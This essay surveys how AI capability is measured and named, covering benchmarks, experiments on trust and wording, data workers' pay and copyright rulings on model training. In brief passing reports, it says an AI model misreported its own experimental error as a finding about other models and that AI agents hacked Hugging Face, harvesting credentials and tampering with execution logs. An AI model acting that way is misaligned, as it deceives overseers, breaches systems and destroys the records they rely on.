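Some drop is inevitable, because any chance of error adds up over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row only 0.978^16, or 70%, of the time. It does much better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half the shortfall comes from versions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from versions that it sometimes got right. Users can learn to avoid the consistent failures, but the occasional ones are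 harder to plan for.

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and thinking for longer helps much less on images than on text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort reduced its score for 16 correct in a row by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision.

People and models also differ in which kinds of question they get right most often. On the questions the team first drafted, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%. The 18 models, tested on the smaller final set, scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64. If machines were moving up the same scale as people, models would first solve the questions that most people find easy.

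The test probably exaggerates how often models fail, because the researchers kept only questions that a model had already answered wrong. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the final questions right, which is less than the best model on one try, and nobody measured whether a person could get 16 in a row right. So Kelly and colleagues have better evidence that machine ability has a different shape from human ability than they do that people are more reliable.

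### Two models with the same score

Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI also calculates the index for individual fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

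The gaps can be wider outside benchmarks. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks in October. A model's score was the share of the criteria for an employee's work that its output met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%, but according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

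A benchmark with fixed answers would not reveal some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after studying many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Epoch had dropped one simple charting task because Fable could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step.

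A month later Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Astra is almost 19 points ahead on 16 in a row. A single number can't show either gap, so the index score is no guide to which model to trust with a picture or a research plan.

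These tasks come from one small research organisation, whose staff graded the results by its own standards. The 17-point gap might be smaller or larger on tasks from a law firm or a warehouse. The gap is still good evidence that models can score similarly on benchmarks and differ widely on a particular kind of work.

### A horse that did arithmetic

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. A psychologist found that the horse was watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, so his correct answers weren't evidence that he could do arithmetic.

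Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the horse Clever Hans as a warning about AI. In the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't take an answer at face value, so they vary the conditions until only one explanation is left.

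Mitchell's criticism also applies to factor analysis, which takes the scores as given. If models do well on many benchmarks partly because similar questions were in their training data, the general factor will partly measure that exposure. The altered versions in *Humanity's First Exam* work a little like the psychologist's control. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise when a detail of the question had been changed.

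Part of this criticism has a good reply. A proof of a new theorem is correct whatever mechanism produced it, and a company that only wants to know whether a model can fix its software doesn't need to know how the model thinks. The criticism is harder to answer when somebody gives a machine a test designed for people. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has other abilities that go with a good memory, because human brains are alike. Nobody has shown that the same abilities go together in machines, and the reversed order of difficulty that Kelly and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that they do.

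### Does ability come in amounts?

Even if one factor ranked every model correctly, it might not show how much better one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, argues that a step from 115 to 130 on an IQ scale isn't the same increase as one from 85 to 100, because the intervals come from the assumptions behind the scale. The essay makes the same argument about Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI set the index's scale by giving one model 130 and another 150, much as Celsius gives freezing water 0 and boiling water 100. Physicists also have laws that define equal intervals of temperature, but nobody has such a law for ability.

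Altman's claim that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that went into it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If the claim is true on one scale, stretching the upper part of that scale enough makes intelligence directly proportional to resources. Every model keeps its rank, and every benchmark prediction stays the same once the curves relating intelligence to benchmark performance are redrawn to match. We therefore can't use the scores to determine which scale is right. Whether progress is slowing or speeding up can also depend on the scale. The choice doesn't affect claims about particular tasks, such as how often a model with a given index score will solve a certain kind of problem.

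Some researchers doubt that even the ranking makes sense. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them pluralists. Realists, by contrast, believe that intelligence is one universal capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a realist definition. Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the direction and distance they have walked. This method works very well on bare ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful, so pluralists think ants and forest animals can't be ranked on a single scale of navigation ability.

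Realists say that both animals are solving one problem, finding a good path, in different ways. Pluralists say that this problem exists only in the observer's description. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the pluralist view. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

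The dispute matters more when comparing language models with people than with each other. Most language models have similar designs, learn from similar text and take the same tests, so a common scale for them is much easier to justify. A ranking of tasks by how well models do them would be nearly the reverse of the ranking for people, so whether a model is "smarter than a human" depends on which tasks are counted.

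### What a single score predicts

A score that ignores all this can still be useful for forecasting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though fewer than a quarter of the possible results were available. Where the results were complete, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation. Using a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. When they used only earlier data to predict scores for 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points.

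Zhu tested whether several factors predict benchmark scores better than one, which is a more direct check than counting factors. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and Zhu predicted each from the other 11. Using several factors instead of one reduced squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1, but a single factor did better when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. The four work benchmarks also didn't form a factor of their own. So these scores reflect more than one ability, but the extra ones add little when forecasting other benchmarks.

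Leading models often differ by less than four or five points, so an error of that size matters a great deal when comparing them, though it hardly matters when comparing one of them with a model that is two years old. The forecasts also cover only benchmarks that developers have already run on many models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predicted score cannot show where a model fails, as running the benchmark can. A company choosing between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would learn more by trying both on its own work for a week.

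## Does the word change what people believe about the systems?

A company can judge two models by trying them on its own work for a week, but people who haven't used a system have little to judge it by except how others describe it. Critics of the word "intelligence" suspect that it makes AI seem more capable, or more like a person, than it is.

AI researchers raised a similar worry about their own programs in the 1970s, when programmers often named a piece of code after the mental ability they hoped it would provide. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. McDermott wanted to keep the field credible and, as Ireson-Paine notes in an essay on the paper, admitted to making the mistakes it ridicules.

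Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. One of its rules turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase. If a programmer had named that rule UNDERSTAND, someone reading the code might conclude that the program understands the patient, even though the rule would do the same thing under any other name. McDermott advised giving such a part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

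Tests and products can have wishful names too. In an encyclopedia article, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) criticizes researchers for using large or varied collections of tasks to support claims about general "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding". She also describes the Albanian prime minister's announcement in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. The title is unnecessary if choosing a bid is purely mechanical. If the choice takes judgement, calling the chatbot a minister doesn't give it any, and Bender thinks the officials are avoiding a duty that voters gave them.

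McDermott's warning applies when people rely on a name instead of evidence, and there is now much more evidence about what AI systems can do than there was in 1976. The warning matters most when a name implies abilities that no one has tested.

### "Hallucination"

When a language model invents a court case or gets a date wrong, its makers and the press often say that it "hallucinated". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) repeats Melanie Mitchell's objection that this is a category mistake. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but usually perceives the world well enough, so the word suggests that the model normally sees the truth and has had a brief lapse. In fact, the model produces true and false dates in the same way, by predicting which words are likely to come next. Sinha thinks the word hides how unreliable this method is.

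This is a good objection to the word, but it doesn't show that a language model has no concept of truth, as Sinha also claims. A witness uses the same memory to recall one car's colour correctly and another's incorrectly, and we don't conclude that witnesses have no concept of truth. Researchers would have to study the models to find out whether they keep track of what is true.

A better word is also hard to find. "Error" is accurate, but it covers wrong sums and spelling mistakes as well as a made-up court case that looks real. "Fabrication" is more specific, but it suggests that the model meant to deceive.

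### One system, several names

Researchers can test whether names affect judgement by describing the same system to different people in different words. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) did this in two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms on several scales, including how human-like and how capable the thing seemed. In the second, 622 people read about a decision-maker that either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated call-centre staff from recordings of their calls. Only the name of the decision-maker changed, and one group read about a human manager instead.

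| Name | Human-like (1–5) | Capable (1–5) | Trust to evaluate staff (1–7) | Trust to assign work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
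| Manager | | | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and the choice of term explained about 14% of the variation in these ratings. But "artificial intelligence" scored below the middle of the scale, so the average person leaned towards disagreeing that it has a mind or intentions. People also saw it as no more capable than a "computer program".

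The label "artificial intelligence" did not increase trust. For evaluating staff, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least, 1.2 points below the "sophisticated statistical model". That is a large effect, about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). For assigning work, they trusted the statistical model least. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating staff, so the task mattered more than the name.

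Some judgements didn't depend on the name. The first group also compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the ratings were much the same for every term. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to think of every term as "not a human". The name also didn't affect answers to questions about whether the procedure was just.

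These results also make it harder to interpret other studies of trust in machines. An earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee used the word "algorithm" and found little difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was called an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence".

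### A chatbot compared to a toddler

In Langer's experiments people only read about a system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues let people use one. They told participants that a travel-booking bot was modelled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group got no description. In every case, trained human operators played the bot without knowing which description the participant had read.

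The 140 people in the main experiment expected more from the bots with capable-sounding descriptions. After planning a trip, they preferred the bots with less capable-sounding ones. On a five-point scale, willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.25 for those described as a toddler or a teenager and 3.42 for those described as an executive or a professional. The competence that the description suggested accounted for about 12% of the variation. Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people compare what they get with what they expected, so the same service seems better when they expected little.

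A second experiment found that willingness to keep using the bot fell quickly as the description became more impressive. A third found that impressive descriptions made people more likely to try the bot. Companies therefore have a reason to promise "a new generation of intelligence" at a launch, even if some customers are disappointed later.

The result may depend on how well the bot works. The hidden operators were professionals, so they could easily outdo a toddler. A bot that often failed might not have benefited from low expectations.

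### Human-like wording

Many critics object less to the name "AI" than to describing it with verbs such as "think", "know" and "decide". In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, such as two personal assistants or two drones. One product in each pair was described in human terms and the other was not. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the one described in human terms 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

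In the first round of this experiment, people seemed to prefer products described with words about thinking. They chose recommendation systems and personal assistants that were said to "know" or "decide" about 56% of the time. In the second round, Inie and colleagues used those words for tutors and shopping assistants instead, and the preference disappeared. Whether people preferred human-like language seems to have depended on the kind of product.

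The largest recent test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Its 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version written in human-like language, where they read, for example, that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read instead that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

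Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. For 12 of them, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and for the thirteenth it was inconclusive. Another 97 people read articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a worse view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So an hour or less of reading can change opinions, but the content mattered much more than the human-like wording.

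This is good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording. Hou and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of headlines. They cite "hallucination" as a word that critics object to, but report no separate result for it. The experiment also didn't test the name "AI", because the plain version of the language-model text still mentioned "today's AI boom".

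### Human-like behaviour

How a machine looks and acts seems to matter more than how people describe it. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, reviews experiments on this. In one, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. In another, which varied several of a robot's features, how human-like it seemed was one of the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed it. Inie and colleagues cite a third experiment, in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat a group of robots' wrong answers to a simple visual task.

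A system can also be made to seem more versatile without seeming more trustworthy. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short explanation. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more versatile but had no other reliable effect. People who thought it was more intelligent also tended to trust it more and see it as more human-like. But Mao and colleagues measured all of these perceptions at once, so they can't tell whether seeming intelligent produced the trust. People who already trust a system may rate it higher on everything.

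### The word "intelligence" itself

None of these experiments varied the word "intelligence" on its own. Langer and colleagues came closest by including the term "artificial intelligence", but people also associate that phrase with films, news stories and products they have used. One of their results suggests that the word isn't needed for the effect. A "decision support system" scored 2.33 for seeming human-like, almost the same as "artificial intelligence".

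Experts and the public may also hear the word differently. Meredith Ringel Morris, who later led the DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, said in a podcast that laypeople who hear "artificial intelligence" imagine what researchers call artificial general intelligence. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021) quotes the passage, in which she added, "I wish we didn't have the term 'intelligence' in AI". Her worry was reasonable for the narrow systems of the time, but a layperson who pictures a general system today is less mistaken.

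In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the public's own metaphors for AI, because people often struggle to state their attitudes directly. Someone who calls AI a tool probably expects something different from someone who calls it a companion or a thief. This is a good way to find out what people think, but it can't show that a word made them think it. A translator who has lost work to a machine, for example, may call it a thief because of that loss.

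### Proposals for a new name

Some critics want to drop the word. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, announced that she would stop using "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because the terms lead the public to overestimate the technology. Inie and colleagues, who include Bender, write "probabilistic automation" instead because they think discussions become clearer when people talk about automating particular tasks.

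Bender's 2026 article offers no replacement for the phrase "artificial intelligence", because Bender thinks it has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. The phrase covers programs that predict protein shapes, match photographs of faces and write text. Using one name for them all lets a company that sells face-matching software benefit from the impression that a fluent chatbot makes, which is a strong argument for naming the particular system. Bender's claim that these systems are all separate and each built for a single purpose is out of date, since one model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

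The philosopher of technology David Gunkel would go back to "cybernetics", the name that McCarthy had wanted to avoid. He objects that "applied statistics" and the joke acronym SALAMI (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences) leave out systems that follow hand-written rules. Cybernetics covers those too, and its standard example is a thermostat, which nobody supposes can think. But the word has a similar history to "artificial intelligence", since it comes from the Greek for a helmsman and its early enthusiasts also likened computers to brains.

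Other names can also mislead. When Stanford's medical centre gave administrators COVID-19 vaccines ahead of front-line staff, it blamed an "algorithm", and staff protested against the algorithm. Baria and Cross, who want a new vocabulary for AI, report that most people took this to mean machine learning, although it was a simple formula that a few people had written. They wonder whether the staff would have blamed the administrators if the hospital had said "formula". Langer's results suggest that a firm that replaced "AI" with "a sophisticated statistical model" might get people to trust it more with judging employees, one of the uses where critics most want them to be careful.

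Sinha argues that such language misdirects public concern and the law. He wrote a week after President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". The legal scholar Daniel Solove treats privacy as a cluster of related protections with no single definition, and Sinha usefully suggests that lawmakers could approach AI in the same way, which wouldn't require a new name.

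Sinha also objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Yet he writes that the agents "harvested leaked credentials" and "tampered with execution logs". It is difficult to describe what the agents did without verbs we normally use for people.

### Would people see a mind anyway?

Perhaps people would treat a fluent machine as a mind whatever it was called. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program, but she still asked him to leave the room while she used it. According to Bender, this happens because we understand a sentence by working out what its author must have meant, which requires us to imagine an author. We do this by reflex, even when a machine produced the text. Bender uses this argument to criticise chatbots, but it also suggests that renaming them would change little.

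Khadpe's experiment gives this view some support. Before using the bot, people who had read a warm description expected it to be much warmer than people who had read a cold one did (3.53 versus 2.71). After using it, the two groups rated its warmth at 3.64 and 3.50, a difference small enough to be chance. But even after people had used the bot, the description still affected whether they wanted to use it again.

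An experiment could test the two explanations together. Researchers would give people the same model for several weeks, half of them under the name "artificial intelligence" and half under a name such as "text automation". Within each half, some people would get a chatbot that says "I" and makes conversation, and others would get plain results. The researchers would plant mistakes in the answers and count how many people caught them, because behavior is better evidence of trust than questionnaire answers. They would also ask participants what else they thought the system could do.

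If the name matters, people whose system is called "artificial intelligence" should miss more of its mistakes and expect more of it, even after weeks of use. If fluency matters more, the effect of the name should fade, while people with the conversational version keep treating the system as a mind. A third group could use a system called "artificial cognition" or "computer intelligence", to separate the effect of the word "intelligence" from the effect of what people have heard about AI.

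The experiment would need many more people than Langer's, which had 40 to 48 in each group. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation requires about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 for the four main versions. It would also be hard to hide that the "text automation" was AI, because most participants would have used a chatbot and would probably recognise this one within minutes.

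## The people whose work is in the training data

Critics of the word "intelligence" also complain that calling a language model intelligent credits it for people's work without mentioning those people. A model can explain how to bleed a radiator because plumbers and householders explained it online, and it puts the most likely fix first because people who were paid to compare answers preferred that order.

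The people behind a model have different claims on it. Writers, photographers and programmers made most of the training data and meant it for other people to read or use, not knowing that anyone would train a model on it. Data workers label, write, rank or check material for pay. In recent years developers have also hired doctors, lawyers and scientists as data workers, on much better terms, to write difficult tasks and the answers a good professional would give.

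### From a forum post to an answer

Suppose a baker named Rosa writes a 300-word forum post about flat loaves and advises readers to leave the dough for forty minutes before shaping it. A web archive copies the page, and a developer's filter keeps it because it reads like a sensible explanation. Before training on the post, the model might give "forty" a 2% chance of following "leave the dough for". Training on it changes the model's weights slightly and raises that chance to 2.1%. If the training text runs to 10 trillion words, Rosa's post is about one part in 33 billion.

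How much of Rosa's advice remains depends on what other people wrote. If hundreds of bakers give similar advice, the small changes to the model add up, and it will tell a beginner to wait about forty minutes. If only Rosa gives it, other text will probably outweigh hers. When a passage appears word for word on thousands of pages, as the chorus of a hit song might, the model may be able to reproduce it exactly. Engineers call this memorisation.

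Now a user asks the finished model about flat loaves, and it drafts two answers. Answer A names the likeliest cause and asks how warm the kitchen is, while answer B lists nine causes in no particular order. Daniel, a data worker, reads both and clicks on A. The developer uses many such clicks to fit a second model, a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

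1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that Daniel prefers answer A to answer B is 50% if their scores are equal and 88% if A leads by 2 points. When Daniel clicks on A, the training program raises A's score relative to B's. The developer then adjusts the language model until it tends to write answers that score well. After thousands of clicks, the model also puts the most likely cause first when somebody asks about a tax bill or a noisy boiler, topics Daniel may never have read about.

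In 2022, OpenAI described using this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Where they disagreed, the model learned a compromise between their preferences.

An expert such as a lawyer might write a contract with a hidden flaw, a sample answer that finds it, and a marking scheme. The developer can have the model attempt the task thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that earn high marks, so the lawyer's sense of what matters in a contract becomes part of how the model reads contracts.

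### Everybody knows what a pothole is

People who build AI systems often think of labelling as work anyone could do. In *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) report on two 90-minute online workshops they held in 2021 with eight practitioners, most of them AI researchers. One, whom they call Amie, coordinated annotators at a labelling company. Her team had to mark potholes in photographs of roads, which sounded like something anyone could do. But the photographs came from Japan, and the streets looked so different from those the annotators knew in places like Canada that the annotators argued over what counted as a pothole.

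Amie also said that engineers changed the instructions every two weeks as they trained and tested the model, without explaining why. Annotators had to drop ways of marking they had just mastered. She said the engineers laughed when she showed them a difficult image.

The practitioners ranked annotators by the kind of knowledge they thought a task needed. Amie would ask an insurer's own underwriters to label data about risk, but would send the job of marking field boundaries to a hundred gig workers. Bennett and colleagues object that finding the edge of a field also takes knowledge. Another participant, Antony, thought people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rushed because they earned 20 or 25 cents per annotation. Careful work lowers a worker's hourly pay at these rates. At 20 cents, someone who guesses in 20 seconds earns $36 an hour, and someone who takes two minutes over an unclear pothole earns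 $6.

Bennett and colleagues connect these attitudes to the history of calculating machines. In the nineteenth century, offices hired unmarried women, who cost less than men, to enter numbers, pull levers and check results. The work needed constant attention and the machines had hardly reduced it, yet people stopped thinking of calculation as requiring intelligence. Bennett and colleagues argue that the idea of an intelligent model similarly shapes how engineers design labelling tasks, and that these simple-looking tasks then reinforce the view that labellers have no skill.

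The pothole story is good evidence that labelling can take judgement, but the evidence for the wider loop is weaker. Bennett and colleagues call their findings illustrative and don't claim that eight people represent the industry. They also spoke to the people who commission and manage data work, not to the annotators. Nobody in the workshops compared a team that talks about intelligence with one that doesn't.

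### What the work pays

In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on people in Kenya who labelled passages about violence, hate and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for such text. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Some said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said that the target was 70 passages, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that its rate also had to cover other costs. Even at that top rate, workers took home less than a third of what OpenAI paid Sama.

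Data work can be insecure in rich countries too. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union probably reaches dissatisfied workers more easily than contented ones, so the survey is a better guide to what these jobs can be like than to what they are like on average.

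Experts earn far more. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, said in late 2025 that its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average. The gap partly reflects years of training that few people have, but it also reflects bargaining power, since a cardiologist who dislikes the terms can return to hospital work.

Beetham, who writes about technology in education, argues that automation makes such work cheaper, moves it abroad and keeps it "always disappeared from view". She points to the thousand or so workers in India behind Amazon's "fully automated" shops. Amazon has disputed that these workers watched shoppers live, and said they mostly labelled data to improve the system. Either way, a shopper told only that the shop was automated would not have known about them.

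Whether the word "intelligence" keeps data workers' pay down is much less certain. Clothing factories pay low wages too, without calling their products intelligent. Economists would expect low pay, whatever the product is called, where many people can do a job, the employer can move it to another country, and the customer never meets the worker. The word may still matter in a smaller way, by making customers less likely to ask who did the work.

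### Nobody's mind

In *Animo nullius*, the historian Jonnie Penn (2023) argues that companies use talk of simulated minds to make taking other people's mental work look like scientific discovery. The title, which means "no persons' mind", adapts *terra nullius*, the Latin phrase for land belonging to no one. European empires used that phrase to justify taking land where people already lived.

Penn begins by describing how loosely the field's founders compared machines to brains. In the early 1950s Marvin Minsky put quotation marks around machine "learning", and by the end of the decade they were gone. Yet several founding theories came from the study of societies. Herbert Simon took ideas for the theorem prover from his own book on how organisations make decisions. Frank Rosenblatt based the Perceptron on Friedrich Hayek's account of how markets work without a central planner. If Penn is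 right, Jordan's proposal to bring economics into AI would return AI to one of its sources.

Penn's best evidence of the metaphor is a lawsuit. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI, and their complaint described a language model's output as "entirely and uniquely reliant on the material in its training dataset". OpenAI replied in August that the ability to produce natural-sounding text was a legitimate advance in a field that seeks to "simulate human reasoning and inference". OpenAI's reply shifts attention from the books and their authors to a simulated mind.

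The comparison with land has two weaknesses. People driven off their land no longer have it, whereas Silverman still has her book. An author stands to lose readers and income, as Wikipedia loses visitors when a chatbot answers their questions. Developers in court also accept that somebody owns the books, rather than claiming they belong to nobody, and argue that the law allows this kind of copying. "Nobody's mind" fits Rosa and Daniel better, because no one names them or asks what they are owed. Penn himself calls his parallels with colonialism "conjectural".

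### Is a model like a schoolchild?

American copyright law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models and disagreed about whether a model learns as a person does.

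In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of Claude, and Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use. The authors feared that it would lead to a flood of competing books, which he compared to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would do the same. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library.

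In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Vince Chhabria also found the training to be fair use, but he rejected the comparison to teaching children to write. He held that such teaching is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to produce countless competing works. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), he asked repeatedly at the hearing whether AI output could flood the market. He thought such a flood could decide a case, but the 13 authors had presented no real evidence of one. Baker Botts' *Kadrey v. Meta* quotes his warning that "in many circumstances" training without permission will be illegal.

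The comparison with a schoolchild determines what counts as harm. We accept that a pupil may grow up to outsell the authors she read, so if a model is a pupil, those authors can't complain about competition from its output. If it is a product, a judge can ask how it affects the people whose work went into it. The law firm Fenwick, in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*, identifies this as one of the two main points on which the judges differed. The other is whether getting books from pirate sites defeats a claim of fair use.

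Chhabria also put the critics' claim about credit in legal terms. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas, so a developer might argue that a model takes only facts and patterns. He found that the patterns were themselves a product of the authors' creative expression, and that Meta needed good writing to get a model that writes well. This finding favored the authors, though other considerations outweighed it.

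In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office found that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. The Office was also unpersuaded by the comparison with human learning. It reasoned that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, while training begins with exact copies, and that a student has no right to copy a whole library to learn from it.

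On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals became the first appeal court to rule on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross, a start-up, had trained a rival search engine on thousands of "headnotes", the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its legal database and keep to 800 characters where they can. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for protection and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete.

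| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company copied | Books, bought and pirated | Books from pirate libraries | Editors' legal summaries |
| What it built | A language model | A language model | A legal search engine |
| Harm from competition | New books by others are not a harm that copyright covers | Could be decisive, but the authors lacked evidence | Ross aimed to be a direct competitor |
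| Was the training fair? | Yes | Yes, for these 13 authors' books | No |
| Later events | Settled | Authors waiting to appeal | Upheld on appeal |

The Ross ruling is the only one of the three from an appeals court, but it concerned a search engine that finds existing opinions, which poses an easier question than a model that writes. The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) points out that the other two rulings do not bind other judges. In July 2026 Chhabria made the writers suing in *Kadrey* wait to appeal until other cases could be appealed alongside theirs. US courts had still not settled the question as of 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

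### Knowing a song by heart

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models held copies of the lyrics of well-known German songs in their weights, and that the European exception for analysing texts by computer did not cover this memorisation. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that the models would reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI had argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learned from their training data as a whole.

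A week earlier, in a case the picture agency Getty Images brought over an image generator, the High Court in London had ruled that a model is not a copy of the pictures it was trained on if it does not store them. The two rulings concern different laws and evidence, and both came from trial courts. Together they suggest that a writer's claim is strongest where a model can repeat the work, which protects the writer of a famous chorus much better than Rosa.

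"Memorise" is another word borrowed from people. Someone who knows a song by heart hasn't infringed copyright, even if she could write out every line, because the law doesn't treat her memory as a copy. The judges in Munich focused on what the model's weights could be made to produce rather than on this comparison, and treated the weights more like a recording.

### Who gets paid

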